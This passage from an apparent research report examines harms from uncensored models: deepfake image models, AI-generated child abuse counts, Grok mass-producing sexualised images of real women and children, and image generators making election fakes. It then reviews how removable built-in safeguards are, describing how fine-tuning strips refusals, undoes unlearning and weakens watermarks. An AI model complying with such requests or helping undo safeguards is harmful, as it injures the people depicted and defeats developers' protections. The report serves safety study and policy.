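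Not everyone depicted was famous. One person labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer review of more than 2,000 deepfake models, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

The number of models meant for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. Many of the models could probably make such images whatever their tags.

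Making one of these models had also become easy. It took a small set of photographs, a good home computer and less than an hour. Uploads of new deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when a new open-weight image model came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the small add-ons uploaded for that image model were designed to depict real people.

Money earned on the site doesn't seem to have been the main motive for uploading. The 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity models received about $1,500 in tips, an average of around 50 cents each. One account had uploaded 975 models, while almost half had uploaded just one.

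None of this activity depended on a language model. Someone who downloads a model that draws a particular actress only has to type what she should be doing. A chatbot's refusal would hardly have affected the 14.9 million downloads. Alterations to image models therefore matter most for sexual deepfakes, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that open image models add considerably to the risk of such images.

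The websites that host the models have more influence. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there. On the other site, the rules applied mainly to the displayed pictures, so a model that could make sexual images of a real woman could stay up if its sample pictures were modest. The site was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and the researchers found none designed for photorealistic images of minors. Hosts can apparently enforce a rule like this when they look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. The data end in December 2024, and the rules may have changed since then.

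### Synthetic images of child abuse

Altered image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, publishes the best-known counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. These included 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385% according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). That percentage implies that the IWF found only 13 videos in 2024, so it mainly shows that AI video of this kind barely existed before.

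The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% in the headline compares half a year with a full year, and the monthly average was 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

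However, the earlier figures imply that the IWF found roughly 7,000 still images in 2024, if it counted them in the same way. That would mean the number fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The counts also depend on where analysts search and what people report to them, so they are better evidence of a serious problem than of its rate of growth.

Some victims are real children whose pictures someone has altered. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which cites the Guardian, a British reporting service had already received 420 reports in 2026 from children who thought someone had faked or altered pictures of them to look explicit. It received 397 in all of 2025.

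The IWF's March statement also cites a poll in which 82% of British adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The poll accompanied a report on images and videos, so it is weak evidence of public concern about uncensored text models. A law that dealt only with chatbots' written answers would not cover the tools used to make these images.

### Chatbots that make images themselves

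Some chatbots produce pictures on request. The user sees one product, but it may combine a language model with an image model, and a refusal at any stage can block the picture.

Grok is one such product that complied. Users could give its account on the social network X a photo and describe the changes they wanted. From late December 2025, they flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

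The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million among all 4.6 million. This estimate includes men and children and covers a slightly longer period, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the lower one. Because the sample is so large, most of the error probably comes from the AI-assisted sorting.

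The estimate for children is less precise. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. However, the CCDH counted sexualised images of people likely to be children, and some of those images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

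*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined users' requests, most of which were to change pictures of existing people. Users asked to put someone in a revealing or fetish outfit in 54.1% of the conversations, and asked for props or effects in 25.5%, such as making the person look wet or adding somebody else for an intimate pose. Users often reached a sexual image through several small edits.

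If Grok had refused, some of these users would have gone to another tool, but many probably wouldn't have, because Grok needed only a photo and a sentence and posted the result where the woman and her acquaintances could see it. Downloading an image model and adapting it to a stranger's likeness takes far more effort than replying to her post. Nobody has measured how many users would have made that effort, but refusals would almost certainly have prevented a large number of deepfakes in this case.

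That doesn't make Grok an uncensored model, because it was a commercial service that xAI could change. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that had found explicit fakes of prominent women still on the platform. xAI removed those fakes. The finding shows that moderation was still failing months later, but not how many new images Grok was making by then.

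Other companies' image generators also comply with requests that their chatbots would probably refuse in text. In the Brennan Center's spring tests, all six generators produced fake election material, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and an image of a police-style raid on a voter registration drive. When researchers repeated the tests in October, only OpenAI had made real improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

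An older test, CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, found that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. That figure is a share of attempts, whereas the Brennan Center found that each of the six generators produced some fake material, so the two results don't show that generators have become more than twice as compliant.

Partial refusals were easy to reverse. Gemini put the ballots back into Runway's picture when the researchers asked. In the first round of tests, ChatGPT's slower mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, but its faster mode then removed the label. Ahmed reports that OpenAI had fixed this by October. An outright refusal would have left the researchers with nothing to edit, though they could still have used another generator.

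### Safeguards for images and for text

A downloaded image model can't protect people in quite the same way as a text model. The table compares the main options.

| Safeguard | Image generator | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of the training data | Can make the model bad at drawing sexual images | Of little use, because scripts and captions need only ordinary language |
| Refusing | Usually the job of a chatbot or filter around the model | Training can build refusals into the weights |
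| Checking the result | Often effective, because the picture shows what it depicts | Difficult, because a script for a scam can look innocent |
| Labelling the result | Possible with visible or hidden marks | Of little use once a cloned voice reads the words aloud |

To make a sexual deepfake, a model must be able to generate sexual images and depict a particular person. Developers can weaken the first ability by keeping sexual images out of the training data, but they can't do much about the second, because the user supplies the photographs. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the images its developer left out. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful training burdensome. They also list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless training data. If they can,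 removing abuse images wouldn't be enough.

A developer cannot leave an equivalent gap in a text model, because any useful model must be able to write a sentence like "I've had an accident and I need money." The model's refusals depend on the purpose of the request, which the user can hide.

Hosted services can check the pictures they produce, but they may miss the harm if they check each one separately. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* argues that safeguards have to consider the whole exchange, including the original photo, any reference pictures, the requested edits and their combined effect. A swimsuit picture may be harmless in an advertisement but abusive as the fourth edit of a colleague's profile photo. A hosted service can examine that history, but someone who runs an image model at home can switch off the filters.

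A service can also restrict how realistic its images look. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes applying a stylised look to certain election images. This suits political images well, since a cartoon of ballot fraud can still illustrate an article but won't pass as a photograph. Stylising would do much less to protect a woman shown in a sexual deepfake, because a drawing can also humiliate her.

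Labels on AI-generated images help only if people or software check for them. Gemini's visible watermark had disappeared by October, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that an invisible one remained. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, but most chatbots don't look for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden adds that the law doesn't require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools. Sexual images also do harm even when nobody thinks they are real, so a label can't repair that harm.

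### Who the law holds responsible

Laws on deepfakes mostly target the people who make or share them, the builders of specialised tools, and the companies that run generators and platforms. For example, the consultant who ordered the fake Biden robocall faced a $6 million fine.

British law on child abuse imagery covers the models used to make it as well as the images themselves. InternetUA reports that adapting a model to make such images, or distributing such a model, is illegal, and that developing a model for hyperrealistic abuse material can bring up to five years in prison. A hobbyist who adapts an image model for this purpose is therefore liable even if someone else generates the images.

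Regulators are putting more pressure on companies over intimate images of adults. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, and treats the European Commission's investigation of the Grok scandal as a test of the EU's existing platform law. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

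App stores can act without a new law. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over the sexualised pictures.

None of these measures is aimed at language models that only write text. Someone who used an uncensored model to write a threat to go with a fake nude could still be punished for the threat or the picture, but the fact that the model's refusals had been removed would be a minor part of the case.

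## Safeguards built into a model and how well they survive tampering

Developers can build protections into a model's weights before anyone downloads them, whereas laws on fraud and deepfakes apply to people who already have a model. These protections matter most for open-weight models, because no provider can monitor their users.

No safeguard built into a model is permanent. Someone who has the weights can alter them, usually through further fine-tuning, until the safeguard stops working. Researchers often measure resistance to this tampering by the number of training steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, using a small batch of text.

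| Safeguard | What the developer does | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | Supplies a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers | Nothing, because the user can leave it out |
| Watermark added during generation | Changes how the software picks words | Nothing, because the user can run other software |
| Watermark in the weights | Makes the model itself favour certain words | Ordinary fine-tuning or merging weakens it |
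| Refusal training | Rewards the model for declining harmful requests | A little further training |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to lose something it has learned | Dozens of steps in many tests |
| Tamper-resistant training | Rehearses attempts to undo a safeguard and trains against them | Several hundred steps at most in outside tests |
| Training-data filtering | Removes dangerous text before the model learns from it | About 10,000 steps in one study, plus the missing text |

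### Watermarks

A watermark lets people recognise text as machine-made. It could help a platform trace large numbers of fake articles to their source, but it doesn't restrict what a model can write.

Most text watermarks steer a model's choice of words. For each word, a secret key puts part of the model's vocabulary on a "green" list, and the software makes those words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 words will use about 50 green ones by chance. A watermarked passage of the same length might contain 90, which would almost never happen by chance.

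The best-known watermarking system is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains that it leaves the model's training alone and changes only the step that picks each word. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes this as influencing the choice between words that are equally likely. Google's documentation shows developers adding the watermark to the program that generates the text. That suits a hosted chatbot, whose operator controls the program, but someone running a downloaded model controls the program themselves and can leave the watermark out.

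A watermark in the weights is harder to avoid. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) altered a model's last layer, which scores each possible next word. Their detector recognised at least 99% of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. After another AI model had paraphrased the passages, it still recognised 91% of those from one watermarked model and 79% from another. The method works only if the developer has never published the original weights, because comparing the two versions would reveal the mark, so it can't help with models people have already downloaded.

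Fine-tuning weakens these watermarks, and can do so unintentionally. When Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned one of their models to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all of its news-style passages but only 70% of its answers to instructions. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested an older method and found that fine-tuning a model on a subject such as mathematics cut detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

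Merging, which combines the weights of several models, can also accidentally remove a watermark. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models. Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark to survive simulated merges, which raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method. Compression does much less damage. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found no visible difference between two common levels of compression. Most uncensored uploads are compressed copies, so they would probably keep any watermark still present in the altered original.

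Even a durable watermark has limited use against misuse. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 10,000 of every million human-written comments on a platform. Bakshi and colleagues tested passages of about 150 words, and a two-line threat gives a detector far less text to analyze. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the AI Act's labelling duties apply from 2 August 2026, and companies can follow a voluntary code to meet them. A propagandist can still download a model that has no watermark.

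### Refusals and unlearning

Refusal training changes a model's usual responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about a poison may still contain information about it from its training text. Earlier research describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, which is why a little further training can bring them back.

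Unlearning is meant to suppress the knowledge itself. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, uses the patterns of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. The developer trains the model to keep these patterns unchanged for harmless text and to make the patterns for dangerous text unrelated to the original ones, so that the rest of the network can't use them. A model trained this way may try to answer a question about a dangerous virus and get it wrong.

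Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove can often be recovered. Casper and colleagues report that outside researchers have repeatedly undone the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to restore the knowledge, as it can be to undo refusals.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the model's weights so that those attempts would fail. This prepares the model only for attempts that the developer has thought of. Papers that introduce such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers have tested them, according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge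 and fluency.

Developers could also teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that anyone who gets it to answer receives instructions that don't work. So far this has been difficult to do reliably. False information taught in one context may not carry over to another, and it can distort the model's answers on related subjects.

### TamperBench

Defences are hard to compare when every paper uses its own tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, to exclude cases where tampering had wrecked the model.

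All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. One ordinary model had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little protection to lose. The 21 included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had strengthened, and only one of these did noticeably better than the original. Its worst score was 0.12 lower, but it scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original, so few people would choose to use it.

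Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Some helped against a much weaker form. One carefully tuned defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in the weaker test but failed in the full-strength one. It might stop a careless or impatient person, but not a persistent one.

The main tests covered models with up to 8 billion weights. Brief tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The scores didn't measure whether the harmful answers were correct, and Hossain and colleagues looked only at safeguards that rely on refusal. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model will stay safe. The results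 for refusals are more definite, since every model in the study could be made to comply.

### Deep Ignorance

If a model never learns a dangerous fact, further training can't uncover it and has to teach it from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a safeguard last longer by removing text related to biological threats from a model's training data and then trying to put the knowledge back.

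Their filter has two stages because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation. The first stage searches for telltale terms, which a language model picked out from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went on to the second stage, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. The second stage is a small AI model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, that estimates whether a document is really about the dangerous topics or only shares some of their vocabulary. A history of vaccination, for example, might contain enough of the terms to be flagged by the first stage but then be cleared by the second.

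The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did, so the computing required is a weak reason for a developer to skip filtering.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the two main filtered models, they used a cruder filter than the design suggests. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document that failed the word search, about 8% of the total, without a second check. They used the second stage for only one of the two models, and only for the last 50 billion tokens. The results are therefore better evidence about heavy filtering, which removes a good deal of harmless biology, than about the more precise method.

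O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should give a score of 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. To address this, they made a set of 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and another of 1,076 questions for which the model rated each answer without being shown the others.

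On the second set of questions, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Circuit breaking gave similar results at this point and was slightly better on the first set.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking or similar methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

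O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents to the training data, on the theory that a model trained on false information would be even harder to correct than one that simply lacked the information. This failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

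Filtering a model's training data can't stop the model from using information that the user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models had not learned the relevant facts in training, but they did well when the summary was in the prompt.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models bad at using such text, even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering therefore made up for a weakness in each method. The combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text.

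How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds less than if it supplied the facts itself. But a beginner may need help finding or understanding the paper, which a model connected to a search engine could give. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, and that a model with no knowledge of a subject may likewise search it less well. They knew of no study that had tested this in large models.

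The *Deep Ignorance* results are also limited because the models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained as chatbots, and because multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work. Several researchers, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review that presents filtering as one of the more promising safeguards, so the review is not an independent endorsement.

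### Protein models

A test published in October 2026 makes filtering look less durable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

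The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As intended, the models became worse at predicting viral sequences but stayed almost as good with other proteins. Larger models lost more, because they would otherwise have learned more. As the unfiltered models grew, their predictions of viral mutations improved considerably. Models trained without viral proteins got only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the corresponding improvement for mutations in other proteins.

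The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered version. Fully restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $14 for a model with 650 million weights and little more than $1 for one with 150 million. Almost anyone could afford these amounts, though Maiwald and colleagues think the cost, which rises with model size, could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

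In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two chips for four rounds of hostile fine-tuning, so one round would cost roughly $50. Ten thousand steps is far more than other safeguards survive, but an individual could still afford to run that many.

Both estimates assume that the person already has the right data. This is realistic for proteins, since most sequences are public, but less so for text about biological weapons. The WMDP documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues relied on reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, about 4,000 times the price of the computing, and they deal only with harmless stand-ins. Producing a dangerous collection would also require experts willing to help. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restricting access to the most sensitive data could make filtering last longer, because their models needed examples from a family of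 viruses to become good at predicting it.

The study covers one type of model, with a single training run for each size and filter. It measures skill at prediction, and nobody has established how much a given loss of that skill reduces the danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a seven-figure computing budget but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

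Further training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests without lowering its score on a test of scientific reasoning. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

After extra training, gpt-oss improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It did better than human experts at some written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point, and lost on the rest. The extra training made little difference in hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for "high" risk in both fields, and this helped it decide to publish gpt-oss.

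The model's safeguards had failed, so its release was acceptable only because its abilities were limited. That justification won't hold indefinitely, because open-weight models have kept improving, as Kimi K3's hacking results show. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day cross the threshold.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, which is a reason to read the study carefully, but one shortcut probably made the company look worse by overstating how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The researchers gave extra training only to gpt-oss and compared it with rival open models as published, though a determined attacker could have improved those too.

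In the same study, OpenAI found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss, for which it had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and o4-mini, which had received the full amount. This is weaker evidence against data filtering than it may seem, because halving the documents on a subject still leaves the model plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything that their word search could find. Filtering also seems to work better against precise knowledge than against habits such as rudeness.

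### What tampering costs

Since enough further training can undo any safeguard, what counts is how much computing, skill and data it takes.

Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning takes computing, skill and data. Computing is the cheapest, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Skill is a barrier for most people, but stronger safeguards don't require much more of it. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can manage a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to manage several thousand. Data can be expensive, but only if the safeguard has removed knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Undoing refusals doesn't require teaching the model anything new about the world.

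These costs fall on the first person who succeeds. If someone spends $50,000 undoing a safeguard and publishes the result, 10,000 people can download that copy without paying any of that cost. They only need to know how to run a program, since other people routinely repackage uncensored models for home computers. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore does little good unless it deters the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

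A safeguard that is expensive to undo may still hold if nobody who can afford to undo it wants to publish the result. Thousands of people want a model that will write violent or erotic fiction, and some of them enjoy making one for others. Hardly any of them would spend tens of thousands of dollars on data about pathogens, because it wouldn't help the model write fiction. A group planning an attack might pay for the data, but it would have good reason to keep the modified model secret.

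Nobody needs to tamper with a model whose training data was filtered if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without filtering. Casper and colleagues looked at what the developers of ten of the most popular open-weight language models of 2025 had reported. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing what would happen if someone tampered with its model. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but they have little commercial reason to do so, because a company pays for its own safeguards while their value depends on what every other company publishes.

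## Which harms can be reduced at the model level

Some safeguards last much longer than others, apparently because some limit a model's knowledge and others limit its propensities. Knowledge is what a model has learned, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. An uncensored model can't explain a procedure it never learned, even if it complies with every request, but any model that writes fluent English can write an insult.

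O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology texts out of their training data, and their models still lacked that knowledge after thousands of steps of hostile training. Two other teams filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. These results seem to conflict, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily learn the facts later. Toxicity and willingness to comply need no precise facts, so a model can acquire them from almost any large collection of text. They call this explanation speculation, and they didn't compare both kinds of filtering on the same models.

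### Training only on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used AI classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of it. After pre-training, every model received the same chat training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

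| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of mildly harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals of the worst material added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone left the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain this by saying that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A difference of 5 points in a small model is weak evidence that filtering makes misuse easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that filtering stops models from complying with harmful requests.

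The gains came from adding text. In one example, the researchers turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For the most harmful pages, they generated dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and says why, then rewrote these as articles about the ethics involved.

Another version reached 8.4%. The researchers marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pre-training. When the trained model wrote an answer, the software discarded continuations that seemed likely to lead to the tag. Someone running a downloaded copy could skip that last step.

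The test also covers only accidental erosion. When O'Brien and colleagues subjected Maini and colleagues' models to hostile fine-tuning, the filtered versions did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered ones. The better training data therefore helps preserve refusals when, for example, a clinic adapts a model to its paperwork, but it has not been shown to stop someone from deliberately removing them.

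### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added abusive text to the training data. They trained several models, each with about a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus a share of posts from the forum 4chan that ranged from 0 to 25%. They then gave the models prompts that tend to draw out abuse and rated the responses for toxicity from 0 to 100.

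| What the researchers did after pre-training | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained it to prefer acceptable answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered it weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered it strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing the numbers inside a model as it generates text, to push it away from the pattern associated with toxic text. It worked much better on the model whose training data included 4chan.

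Li and colleagues explain this with geometry. A model represents a concept as a direction in a space of numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

*E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept overlaps with nothing else, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, even the best arrangement would give an average of about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, and it fell sharply as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity is a rare concept, pushing a model away from it also pushes the model away from unrelated things. More examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own.

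The strongest steering made the model trained with 4chan posts much worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering had little effect on this ability. The benefit of adding 4chan posts shrank once they made up more than a tenth of the training data, and Li and colleagues don't claim that a tenth would be right for other models.

The result is less encouraging for downloaded models than the paper's title suggests. A user who holds the weights can leave out the steering and the polite instruction, and without them the model trained with 4chan posts is the more toxic of the two. But training without any 4chan posts doesn't solve the problem either, since that model still scored 41.4. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on clean text made earlier models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but a prompt could still bring it out.

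### Whole fields and narrow topics

Casper and colleagues reviewed these and other studies by type of harm. They conclude that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not for simple propensities such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

Their review also complicates the hypothesis, because filtering has failed for some niche scientific topics. Knowledge of a niche topic should have been easy to remove, since it is precise and comes from few documents. Filtering may fail there because a model can infer the missing knowledge from what it knows about the surrounding field. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded a good deal of harmless biology, which may be part of why it worked. If so, a developer can't make the safeguard durable without weakening the model in some areas close to the dangerous topic.

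Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack computers without also limiting its ability to help defend them, since both draw on the same knowledge.

### One mechanism for many harms

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that writing malware and writing hate speech rely on the same small set of weights, so the two may not need separate safeguards.

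The researchers collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of open models and estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the remaining ones to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Afterwards the models produced far less harmful text, even under strong jailbreaks, and did nearly as well as before on most tests of general ability.

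Removing weights identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical violence. These weights barely overlapped with those needed for trivia questions.

Much of this supports the distinction between knowledge and propensity. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Orgad and colleagues couldn't use the same method to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge had survived. The recovery wasn't always complete, and some answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

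The study shows that safety training does more than add a thin layer of refusals. The weights responsible for harmful answers were easiest to separate in models that had been through safety training. In snapshots of one model's development, a separation that went beyond refusals appeared only once the model was learning to prefer acceptable answers. When the researchers disabled an altered model's refusals, it often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. A harmful propensity can therefore be weakened inside a model, although further training can restore it.

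If the mechanism is shared, a safeguard against one kind of compliance will tend to affect the others. If someone found a version that survived tampering, it would cover both fraud and hate speech. But a shared mechanism makes precise safeguards difficult. The altered models refused more harmless questions about personal finance, presumably because the subject is close to topics they had learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense".

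Similarly, a small part of a model seems able to determine whether it refuses a request, according to 2024 research cited by Stokel-Walker. A person who removes refusals to get violent fiction will therefore usually end up with a model that also helps with malware.

### Five criteria

A safeguard built into a model has the best chance of reducing a harm when five things are true:

1. **The harm needs rare knowledge.** Otherwise there is nothing to leave out.
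2. **Developers can find that knowledge in the training data.** A filter needs something to search for, such as technical terms that seldom appear elsewhere.
3. **The knowledge or text has few benign uses.** Every refusal or gap in the model's knowledge also affects honest users.
4. **A harmful request is recognisable without context.** The model sees the request but not what the user does with the answer.
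5. **The knowledge is hard to look up.** If a search engine supplies it in a minute, withholding it achieves little.

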